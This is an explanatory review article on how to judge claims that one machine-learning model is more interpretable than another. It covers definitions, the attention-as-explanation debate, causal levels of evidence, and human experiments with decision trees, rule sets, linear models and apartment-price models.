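# Standards of Evidence for Claiming One Model Is More Interpretable Than Another

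## What it means to say one model is more interpretable than another

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a model gets from its input to its output. A model is a procedure that a computer has fitted to data. It might take in a loan application and return a risk score, or take in a sentence and return the next word. Some models are short enough to write on an index card. Others consist of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one applicant got a high score and another a low one. Researchers who work on simpler or more orderly models often recommend them on the grounds that people can understand them better than the alternatives.

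The usual claim of an interpretability advantage, "model A is more interpretable than model B", doesn't specify who has to understand the models, what they want to do with that understanding, how it is measured, or what the comparison holds equal. An engineer with a week to find a bug and a nurse with two minutes to judge an alarm could correctly rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Whether one model is more interpretable than another can depend on what the comparison holds equal. A ten-line list of rules that is right 70% of the time is probably easier to follow than a large network that is right 95% of the time. This is weak evidence about rule lists and networks in general, because a network simplified until it was right only 70% of the time might be easy to follow too. In a matched comparison, the researcher makes the two models equal in whatever else could explain the difference,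 such as accuracy, size, training data or loss (the error score that training reduces).

### What there is to understand inside a model

The models people usually call interpretable are small and familiar. A decision tree is a branching set of yes-or-no questions (is income above 30,000? has the applicant missed a payment?), and each path through it ends in a prediction. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in many layers, with a simple non-linear step between them. Each layer works on the numbers the previous layer produced, which are called activations.

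A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention uses a weighted average to mix information from other tokens into each token's list, then another step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every possible next token.

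To describe such a network piece by piece, researchers have to decide what the pieces are. The obvious choice is the unit, a single component such as a neuron or a channel of an image network. But one unit may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they take to stand for one concept, whether or not any unit lines up with them. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations with a few active features out of many. A circuit is a small part of a network that the researchers who found it say carries out one task. To check claims about any of these parts, researchers often use ablation, which means removing the part, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and seeing what changes in the output.

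A model's latent representation is the set of internal variables it computes between its input and its output. Some researchers train models in the hope that these variables will match real factors behind the data, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. Others want a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others (rain makes roads wet, and wet roads cause accidents). In both cases, researchers can sometimes generate the data themselves, so they know the true factors or graph in advance. They can then check the recovered structure against this known one, which is called the ground truth.

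### Definitions and ways of measuring

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part, including each input and weight, makes intuitive sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether anyone can prove that it will converge on a unique solution. Lipton distinguished all three from post-hoc explanations, such as a picture or sentence that accompanies a prediction, which may convey useful information without showing how the model works.

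A model can be highly interpretable in one of these senses and much less so in another. Linear models have algorithmic transparency, which deep networks lack. But no one can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, which makes it less decomposable. Even a readable weight can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees are interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

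A decision tree far too large to understand as a whole may still be quick to use on a single case, because a person predicting its output follows only one path. Experiments in which people try to predict models' outputs can test this directly. Researchers still sort models by Lipton's meanings. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses them to classify its candidates and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. By that standard, calling a model a decision tree does not establish that it is simulatable unless its depth is also given.

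Once a researcher has picked a meaning, there is the matter of how to test it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and laid out three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the model's help, and the researcher counts whether they catch more errors.
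- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a new input, or say what would have to change in the input to change the output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher computes a proxy, such as the number of non-zero weights or the depth of a tree.

Proxies are easy to measure, but they are only as good as the earlier human experiments that tie them to understanding. They also fail when the models being compared are of different kinds. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (stored examples that it matches new cases against). Both are "sparse", but in different units, and a prototype can hold far more information than a feature. A smaller model is also not always better for the user, since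 an expert may prefer a somewhat larger one that confirms facts the expert already knows. They argue that the evaluation should match the claim, so someone who says a model helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of papers from 2014 to 2020, found that 33% evaluated their method with only anecdotal evidence, while 58% used some quantitative evaluation. Tests on people are much rarer. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) narrowed a keyword search to 237 papers that claimed explainability for humans. It found that 54% reported a human evaluation, or 0.7% of all the explainable-AI papers in the search. The search covered titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some experiments, but it would have to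 have missed a great many for human evaluation to be common.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A test on people can also measure the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, how closely it matches what the model computes, from its plausibility, how convincing people find it. They think the worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a persuasive explanation of it, and mistakes that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

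"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" uses an imaginary system to show that users can perform better with explanations without understanding the model. The system highlights words in a text as its "reasons", but it picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and distrust the punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A study in which people do better with model A's explanations may therefore show that A is more useful without showing that anyone understands it.

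Jacovi and Goldberg also apply this to models that researchers call "inherently interpretable". They treat the label as a claim that needs checking like any other, and their example is attention mechanisms.

This attention was part of a recurrent network, an older kind of language network that reads a text word by word. The attention step gives each word a weight, the weights add up to one, and the network classifies the text from the weighted average. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map over the text and took the bright words to be the reasons for the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reasoned that if the weights were faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

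"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention ranks words in much the same order as other measures of importance, and whether changing the attention weights changes the prediction. Neither held up consistently. The first test compared the ranking by attention with the ranking by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average for film reviews was 0.37. The second test shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one scathing review, the network put heavy weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative. An alternative set of weights emphasized "was" and gave the same score. There were exceptions. When a network classified hospital notes as showing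 diabetes, a few telling words did carry the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

Jain and Wallace's tables also include a better comparison than most between two kinds of model. They ran the gradient test on a simpler network that processes each word separately before the weighted average. The agreement rate rose on every dataset, including from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews. The simpler network performed about as well as the recurrent one on the classification tasks, so the comparison there is roughly matched on accuracy. It performed markedly worse on question answering, so the higher agreement there is weaker evidence. Agreement with gradients is also a limited measure, since Jain and Wallace themselves decline to treat gradients as ground truth.

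Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings lead to the same output. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand, one text at a time, whereas a real network computes its weights with parts trained together with the rest of the network. They asked for baselines as well. When they forced all weights to be equal, the score on one news dataset barely changed (0.960 against 0.964), so little could be learned about attention from that dataset. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On some texts the weights varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative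 weights look less remarkable.

Finally, they trained whole networks to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not move as far from the originals as in the hand-made versions. But when they gave both sets of weights to a simple model that sees each word without its context, it scored 0.905 on film reviews with the original weights and only 0.700 with the substitutes. On one of the four datasets, about anaemia, the substitutes did just as well.

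Both sides agree that alternative attention weights exist for networks of this kind, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation cautious. They defend attention only as a plausible or partial explanation. Researchers working on current models remain cautious. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models use a word after being told not to, found that in the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received nearly the same share of total attention in failures (0.011) as in successes (0.012). The study treats attention weights as a sign of where information is routed, not of what the model uses.

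### Why a few good examples cannot settle a comparison

Most readers first see a claim that one model is more interpretable than another in a figure that shows, for example, six units from the new model, each with texts or images that obviously belong together, beside units from the old model whose examples have no clear theme. Such a figure shows only that the new model has some interpretable units. If both models have 10,000 units and one in a hundred is interpretable, each has about a hundred interpretable units, which is more than enough to fill the figure from either model. To learn how common interpretable units are, a researcher has to draw units at random or report on all of them.

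The figure also lacks a baseline. People are good at finding a theme in any handful of texts, and automatic scores for descriptions of features can also be high even on random structure, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A null baseline, such as a network with random weights, shows how high the score can be when there is nothing meaningful to find.

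The team that built the new model may have spent months examining it with purpose-built tools, but only an afternoon on the rival. Part of the measured difference between the models then comes from unequal searching, and only an equal search with equally suitable tools can remove it. Searching for failures is just as open to abuse. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough for a case where it fails will find one. They would rather researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, than keep producing counterexamples. Two equally interpretable models can be made to look different by showing the best cases of one and the worst cases of the other.

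Even a fair sample of examples can fit more than one interpretation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data contains male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. One neuron becomes active for every doctor and makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish. It could be a "doctor" neuron, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or a "male" neuron, in which case it may be harmless. Every training example fits both readings, so distinguishing them requires a different kind of input, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor. Lee and colleagues argue that an interpretation has to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so it should include advance predictions about inputs like that one. They doubt that heat maps and similar displays usually provide any such predictions.

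### Three rungs of causal claims

Much of the dispute over attention was about whether the highlighted word caused the output or merely accompanied it. Joshi and colleagues classify such claims using the ladder of causation, a framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal, where a language model turns down a harmful request.

On the rung of association, the researcher only observes. For example, a probe, a small classifier that takes one layer's activations as input, predicts whether the model will refuse. If it succeeds, then p(y | h) ≠ p(y), meaning that knowing the activations h changes the probability of refusal y. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model itself may not use the information.

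In an intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations with a chosen value and checks whether the rate of refusal changes, that is, whether p(y | do(h := h′)) differs from p(y). Ablation is one kind of intervention. A positive result shows that this change affects refusal on the tested prompts. It does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, because other parts of the network might have the same effect, or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack.

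A counterfactual claim concerns one case that has already happened, such as whether a prompt that got a harmful answer would have got a refusal if the activations had been different. Researchers can rerun the same prompt with one change, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also requires a statement of what stays fixed while the one thing changes, and they list it as an open question when rerunning a transformer meets this requirement.

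Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, and a comparison needs sufficient evidence for both models. If a team ablates parts of model A but only inspects correlations in model B, it cannot conclude that A's parts matter more to A's behaviour than B's parts do to B's.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, assigned one rung to the method behind each claim and one to its wording, and recorded a gap wherever the wording was on a higher rung. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. Most of these gaps were one rung, typically where a paper described the result of an intervention as "the circuit". In 12.4% of all claims the gap was two rungs, as when a paper concluded from a successful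 probe that "the model encodes X".

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs under human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Opus, then classified all the claims again from identical instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. The wording score fell short of 0.6, the threshold the team had set beforehand for substantial agreement. All seven models chose the same rung for the wording in only 34.4% of cases. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across the models, with Opus at 42% in this second classification.

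The share also depends on the coding rules. A hedge did not lower a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When the team stopped counting gaps that rested only on "the" or on a conventional verb, the share fell to 47%. Joshi and colleagues say that they measured how a reader could take the wording, and that the figure is not evidence that the findings are wrong. They also treat the most common verb inconsistently. The audit's codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist they offer to other researchers, in the same appendix, gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only association. Under the checklist, a researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" has not overclaimed.

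## Predicting the output of decision trees, linear models and neural networks

The most common claim about relative interpretability is that people can understand decision trees, rules and linear models better than neural networks. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) cites several papers that rank trees and rules at the top for comprehensibility and neural networks near the bottom. If this ranking holds for simulatability, people given a model should be able to work out a tree's output more often, or faster, than a network's.

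### How a simulation experiment works

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on 1,000 people whom they recruited online. Each participant went through the same steps for a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order:

1. The participant saw a drawing or worksheet of the model and one input, for example a = −85 and b = −17.
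2. The participant worked out the model's answer, yes or no. This is forward simulation.
3. The participant then saw the same input with one number changed (a = −89, say) and answered a "what if" question: what would the model answer now?

The researchers marked both answers against the model's real output and recorded how long each one took.

Participants saw the decision tree as a flow chart. For logistic regression, a linear model that turns its total into a probability, they filled in blanks on a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its weight, added the products and a constant, converted the total t into 1/(1 + 2.7^(−t)), and answered yes if the result was above 0.5. The neural network's worksheet used the same layout for every node, with one page per layer. For the "what if" question, participants could see the numbers they had already filled in but had no blanks for a second calculation,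 because Slack and colleagues wanted to know whether people could tell how a small change would affect the answer without running the whole model again.

In Slack and colleagues' example, a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model needs both skills. The attorney may want to check that the score is correct, and then argue about how much it would change if one fact about the client were different. Slack and colleagues treat being able to do both tasks as the minimum for calling a model interpretable in this local sense. People who can do them may still not understand the model as a whole.

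The scoring has to allow for guessing. The right answer was yes for half of the inputs, and the change reversed the answer half of the time. A participant who guessed at random would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

The data were artificial, with two, three or five inputs called a, b, c and so on, so nobody could use outside knowledge. They were simple enough for all three kinds of model to reach 100% accuracy on new cases. The models were therefore matched on accuracy and training data, which is unusual in such studies, but they still differed in size.

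### What 930 people could predict

Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said that they had really tried.

| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

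Trees did best on every measure. The ranking of logistic regression and the neural network is less clear. In forward simulation, logistic regression beat the network by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance. Slack and colleagues suggest the gap was small because the two worksheets were so similar. The gap was larger on the "what if" question, where participants' answers about the network were statistically indistinguishable from guesses.

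In the same counts, 83% of the people who simulated the tree correctly were also right about the changed input, compared with 72% for logistic regression and 61% for the network. Many people who could carry out the network's arithmetic still could not correctly predict how it would respond to a change.

The display may explain some of the trees' lead on the "what if" question. A flow chart has no blanks to fill in, so participants could follow it again with the new input, while those with a worksheet could not easily redo the sums. The worksheets also included an unnecessary exponent calculation, since the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero. A better worksheet might have raised the scores for both logistic regression and the network.

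Slack and colleagues describe the networks as having one hidden layer of three nodes, although the worksheet they reproduce has two such layers. Even at this small size, some participants took more than 30 minutes to simulate a network, and the researchers had already dropped a dataset with ten inputs because pilot participants took too long. No one could work through a network of practical size this way. The experiment is good evidence about small models on a page. The house-price experiments in the next section use a more realistic task.

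### Counting operations

Nobody can run an experiment with people for every model, so Slack and colleagues used a proxy, the number of operations a computer performs to run the model on one input. They modified the prediction code to count every arithmetic and true-or-false operation, and treated looking up a stored value as arithmetic.

At each question in a decision tree, the computer uses three operations to look up a value, check whether it has reached a leaf (an end point with an answer), and make a comparison. One example input took 17 operations to pass through five questions and reach its answer, and another took 32 to pass through ten questions in the same tree. Both totals fit the formula 3d + 2, where d is the number of questions on the path and the other two operations handle the leaf.

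Suppose a bank's model decides on an applicant with an income of 28,000, one missed payment and four years in the same job. A tree might ask whether the income is above 30,000 (no) and then whether the applicant has missed a payment (yes), and refuse the loan. With two questions, that takes 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 operations. A linear model might compute

0.1 × 28 − 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 − 3 = −0.9

with income in thousands, and refuse because the total is below zero. If look-ups count here too, this takes three look-ups, three multiplications, three additions or subtractions and one comparison, or 10 operations. In general, a linear model with n inputs takes 3n + 1.

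The two models need about the same number of operations at this size, but not at larger sizes. Adding an input to the linear model adds three operations, as does adding a question to every path of the tree, but the extra question also doubles the number of leaves. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves therefore needs only 32 operations for any one prediction, while a linear model with 1,000 inputs needs 3,001.

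Before collecting data, Slack and colleagues registered predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the number of operations increased. People did take longer, but accuracy fell clearly only for trees, with no clear trend within logistic regression or neural networks. The researchers think the range of operation counts for those two may have been too narrow, or that some participants did not understand the worksheets at all.

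A bigger problem with using the count to compare kinds of model is that every network took more operations than every logistic regression, so the data cannot separate the effect of being a network from the effect of needing more operations. Operations also differ in how much human work they take. Noticing that a box in a flow chart is a leaf takes a glance, while multiplying −220 by −0.09 usually takes a calculator, but each counts as one operation. Researchers who compare transformers by the size of their circuits rely on a similar proxy.

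### Tables, trees and rules

Anyone can rewrite a decision tree as a table or a list of rules without changing its outputs. If people are better at predicting those outputs from one format than from another, the advantage comes from the presentation.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions can combine several inputs in one weighted sum. According to Piltaver and colleagues, participants classified a case, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. Participants answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats, and they voted tables the easiest to use.

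Trees beat everything else in Slack's experiment but lost to tables in this one. Piltaver and colleagues point out that the participants were all business students with no experience of any of the formats, and that the models predicted only two classes. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes two experiments with other results. One, on investment strategies, favoured trees over a hierarchical table. In the other, structured if-then-else text beat both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. The best format seems to depend on the question people have to answer.

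The question people are asked also matters within a single format. Piltaver and colleagues gave 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node, the depth of the tree, and what they called question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf that someone has to reach to answer. Question depth mattered most, though earlier work had usually overlooked it. This supports Slack's decision to count operations along one path rather than measure the size of the whole tree, at least for questions about one case.

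### What slows people down in a set of rules

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) kept the format fixed and changed one kind of complexity at a time. It used decision sets, collections of if-then rules such as "if rainy and grumpy, or calm, then dairy or vegetables". The study presented the rules as the output of a machine learning system that recommended either meals or medicines to aliens, but the researchers wrote them by hand, which gave them full control over the length and structure. They chose aliens so that participants would not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

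Participants did three tasks. They chose a recommendation that followed from the rules (simulation), checked a given recommendation (verification), and said whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one observation changed (counterfactual). Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, one for each combination of three kinds of complexity and two settings. They recruited 150 people for each experiment but kept only the 52 to 70 who did well enough on practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the tasks.

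New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules, slowed people down the most. Each additional concept added about six seconds in both settings. An extra line added about one second, and an extra term in a rule's output added about two. The effects of length were statistically significant in only one of the two settings after correction for the number of tests. Repeating the same condition in more of the rules had no significant effect.

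Lage and colleagues expected that naming a concept and defining it once would help, as it often does in ordinary writing. Instead, people were about 8 seconds faster in the meals setting and 13 seconds faster in the medicines setting when the rules spelled out the combination each time, possibly because the definitions made the rules harder to scan. This is a problem for measuring simplicity by length, because a named concept can shorten the rules that use it and still make them slower to use.

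None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants knew to put accuracy before speed, and Lage and colleagues think people took longer over the difficult rules until they got them right. With a strict time limit, the same difficulty might have led to mistakes. The type of task did affect accuracy. Participants made more errors on counterfactual questions than on simulation, much as participants in Slack's study found the "what if" question the harder one for neural networks.

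### Ratings and performance

Asking people how easy a model is to understand is much cheaper than testing them. In Lage's experiments, the ratings mostly followed response times, and people gave worse ratings to rules with more lines and more concepts. But people were no less accurate with those rules, so the ratings reflected effort better than accuracy. Lage and colleagues add that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which gives them a reason to prefer any fast task.

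A rating can also be high when people have no way to predict the model's output. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a model that adds separate contributions from individual features to one number from a black box. The black box is a large collection of trees that captures how the features interact. They showed 57 students at one university three models each and asked them to rate how easy each model was to understand and explain, from 1 to 5. Every student rated a linear model with seven features and a six-feature PIE model whose black box made up 10% of the prediction. The third model was either a linear model with 14 features or a PIE model whose black box made up 40%.

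The differences were small. People rated the PIE model with a 10% black-box part almost as highly as the short linear model, and higher than the linear model with 14 features. Ratings fell when the black-box part grew to 40%. In their comments, people called that model vague and less trustworthy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that PIE is about as understandable as a linear model with the same number of terms, but their survey shows only that it looks that way, because nobody had to predict anything. A person could add up the seven numbers for one case, including the black-box part, but if a feature changed, that part could change too, and the person couldn't tell from the page by how much. With the 14-feature model, people could work out the new answer exactly. A "what if" question might therefore have reversed the ranking.

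The 10% was also generous. Wang and colleagues tested PIE on eight datasets and measured how much of the variation explained by the full model was due to its readable part alone. The share was less than half on four of the datasets, including one on energy use where it was about 20%.

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) tested performance in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*. Their model, SPAM, adds up contributions from single features and pairs of features. They compared it with an ordinary linear model and with a neural network explained by LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a black box's behaviour around one input. All three classified birds from named attributes, such as beak shape, that a separate network had extracted from photographs.

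Each participant first studied eight photographs with the model's explanations, four for each of two species. The participant then saw five new explanations without the photographs and guessed which species the model had predicted. Each experiment had 150 participants. With explanations of seven terms, average accuracy was 71% for SPAM, 67% for the linear model and 65% for the network with LIME, while random guessing would give 50%. SPAM's lead over each was statistically significant, though only narrowly for the linear model (p = 0.038).

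About three of SPAM's seven terms were pairs of features, so its explanations included around ten features while the others included seven. To check whether this extra information explained the result, Dubey and colleagues varied the number of terms for SPAM and LIME. Accuracy was highest at seven terms for both and fell when they added more, which suggests that listing more features would not have helped LIME match SPAM.

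To remove careless participants, Dubey and colleagues kept only those who got the first of the five questions right, and scored them on the other four. Half of all guessers would pass that filter. Passing also depended partly on which model a participant saw, so the groups who saw different models may no longer have been alike.

The bird study's task also differs from Slack's because participants never had the model or the input, only an explanation of the prediction they were trying to guess. They could succeed by learning what explanations for each species tend to look like, so their accuracy is useful evidence about the explanations but weaker evidence that anyone could simulate the model. If LIME described the network badly, the resulting errors also counted against the network. With those reservations, neither study gives much support to the idea that linear models are far easier to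 predict than neural networks, since the linear model's lead was only two points here and four in Slack's forward simulation.

### Large trees, small networks and comparisons across families

Lipton's claim that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree remains untested. Slack and colleagues raise the same possibility, but they did not show participants trees or linear models as long as their largest networks, because these might not have fitted on the screen. They report that participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and suggest that people may struggle with any model of more than 100 operations, but say they cannot tell whether the networks' length or their type caused the failures.

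The operation count gives a rough idea of how large a tree would have to be for a fair test. Under the loan example's counting rules, the two-input network on Slack's worksheet takes 61 operations, about the same as a path of 20 questions in a tree. A balanced tree with paths that long has about a million leaves. Finding its answer for one case would still take only 20 simple comparisons, which is probably easier than the network's arithmetic if the person had a way to find their place in the diagram.

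The tree loses most of its advantage when the question is about the whole model. A person might have to check hundreds of thousands of paths to find out whether anyone with a missed payment can get a loan. With a linear model, a person can answer a related question immediately, since the sign of a weight shows whether a missed payment counts for or against every applicant. So the common belief is well supported for small trees, and probably for large ones if people use them one case at a time. It has much less support as a general claim about trees, and even less for linear models.

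*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark of 16 methods on 216 datasets, argues that no one can compare interpretability directly across model families in a consistent and objective way, because tests on people are subjective and nearly impossible to standardise. It compares families only on predictive performance, robustness and training time. Within a family, it compares interpretability by counting non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees.

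The number of nodes in a tree can't be compared directly with the number of coefficients in a linear model, and even the operations Slack counts take people different amounts of effort in a tree and in a worksheet. But Slack's experiment compared the three families directly, by measuring the share of correct answers and the minutes people took. Those measures mean the same thing for a tree as for a network, as long as the researchers state the task, the display and the size of the models. The results apply only to those conditions, so it is worth running more experiments with different displays and sizes.

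Counts can also mislead when comparing models within a family. A polynomial model is harder to read than its number of terms suggests, according to the benchmark paper, because some terms are squares or products of several inputs. Similarly, Lage found that one new concept in a set of rules added as much time as five or six new lines. In the benchmark, GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree, produced trees with far fewer nodes than the standard method and only slightly lower accuracy, but it took around 100 times as long to train. Fewer nodes should help anyone who wants to read the whole tree, but Piltaver's results suggest that path length would be a better measure for someone who uses the tree one case at a time.

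## Catching errors with transparent price models and prototype image classifiers

People who can predict a model's output do not necessarily make better decisions with it. A loan officer could reproduce a credit score exactly and still approve a bad loan because the score was wrong. Supporters of transparent models usually expect people who can see how a prediction came about to accept it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people a task with a known answer and a model that helps with most cases but fails on some.

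### Apartment prices with a clear or hidden model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting any data.

Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model. All of them saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, its maintenance fee and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants saw either its weights (the clear version) or just its prediction (the black box). The two-feature model was

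price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so it valued an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet at $840,000. The eight-feature model had the same two weights and the same constant, plus weights for the other six facts. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments on which the two models then agreed, so people got the same advice whichever version they saw. A fifth group had no model at all.

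In the main experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were chosen because the model would overprice them. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so its prices are too high for small apartments with many bathrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both models priced at about $1.5 million.

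### Predicting, following and correcting the model

People who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its output more accurately than the other groups predicted the output of theirs (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001, where t is the difference divided by its standard error). But visible weights helped only when there were few of them, and people made their largest errors with the clear eight-feature model.

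On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they should have followed it closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely people followed the clear two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.5), although they had expected people to follow the clear one more closely. People did report slightly more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

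That comparison changes both the visibility of the weights and the number of features, so their effects could cancel out. The tables in the paper's appendix separate the two, and together with the reported group differences they show mixed results. In the main experiment, people's final estimates were slightly further from the model's predictions when the model was clear than when it was hidden (p = 0.016). In a later experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and their final estimates were slightly closer to its predictions when it was clear (p = 0.041). They also moved a larger share of the way from their first estimate to the model's prediction when the model was clear (p = 0.001). Since the effect changed direction between experiments, transparency had no dependable influence on whether people followed good advice.

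The most surprising result was that people who saw a clear model stayed closer to its inflated prediction for the invented three-bathroom apartment than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003). The effect was small. The appendix tables imply an average gap of about $37,000, or a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. On the real two-bathroom apartment, the two groups didn't differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction, but people with a clear model ended up further from the true price (p < 0.001). People with no model did best on that apartment.

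Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were similar, but the gap on the invented apartment grew to about a third of a standard deviation. The gap disappeared in the experiment where people wrote down their own estimates first (p = 0.85).

One explanation is that the weights draw attention away from the apartment, so people overlook the odd number of bathrooms unless they have already thought about the price. The researchers tested this on 800 more people, using only the two-feature model. Without a warning, people with the clear version again corrected its errors less on both unusual apartments (p < 0.001). When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the differences were no longer significant, although some of the gap may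 have remained for the stranger apartment, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10). Overall, the harm appeared in three of the four experiments.

### What identical models can and cannot show

All the models gave the same advice on ordinary apartments, so differences in how people responded to that advice can only come from how the models were presented. Comparisons between a decision tree and a neural network rarely have this advantage. Even if the two are equally accurate, they make different mistakes, and people may find one model's mistakes easier to spot for reasons unrelated to transparency.

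For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether linear models are better to work with than neural networks. The black box was a linear model with its weights hidden, not a neural network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that the two-feature model may have looked crude to people who could see six facts it ignored.

The researchers also note that they designed the traps by reading the weights. They could see from the $350,000 the model added for each bathroom where it would fail, and finding the same flaw in a black box would have taken a lot of testing. Transparency therefore helped the researchers, who had time to study the whole model, but slightly hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another. Anyone who claims that transparent models help people catch errors should specify whether those people are studying the model or using its predictions.

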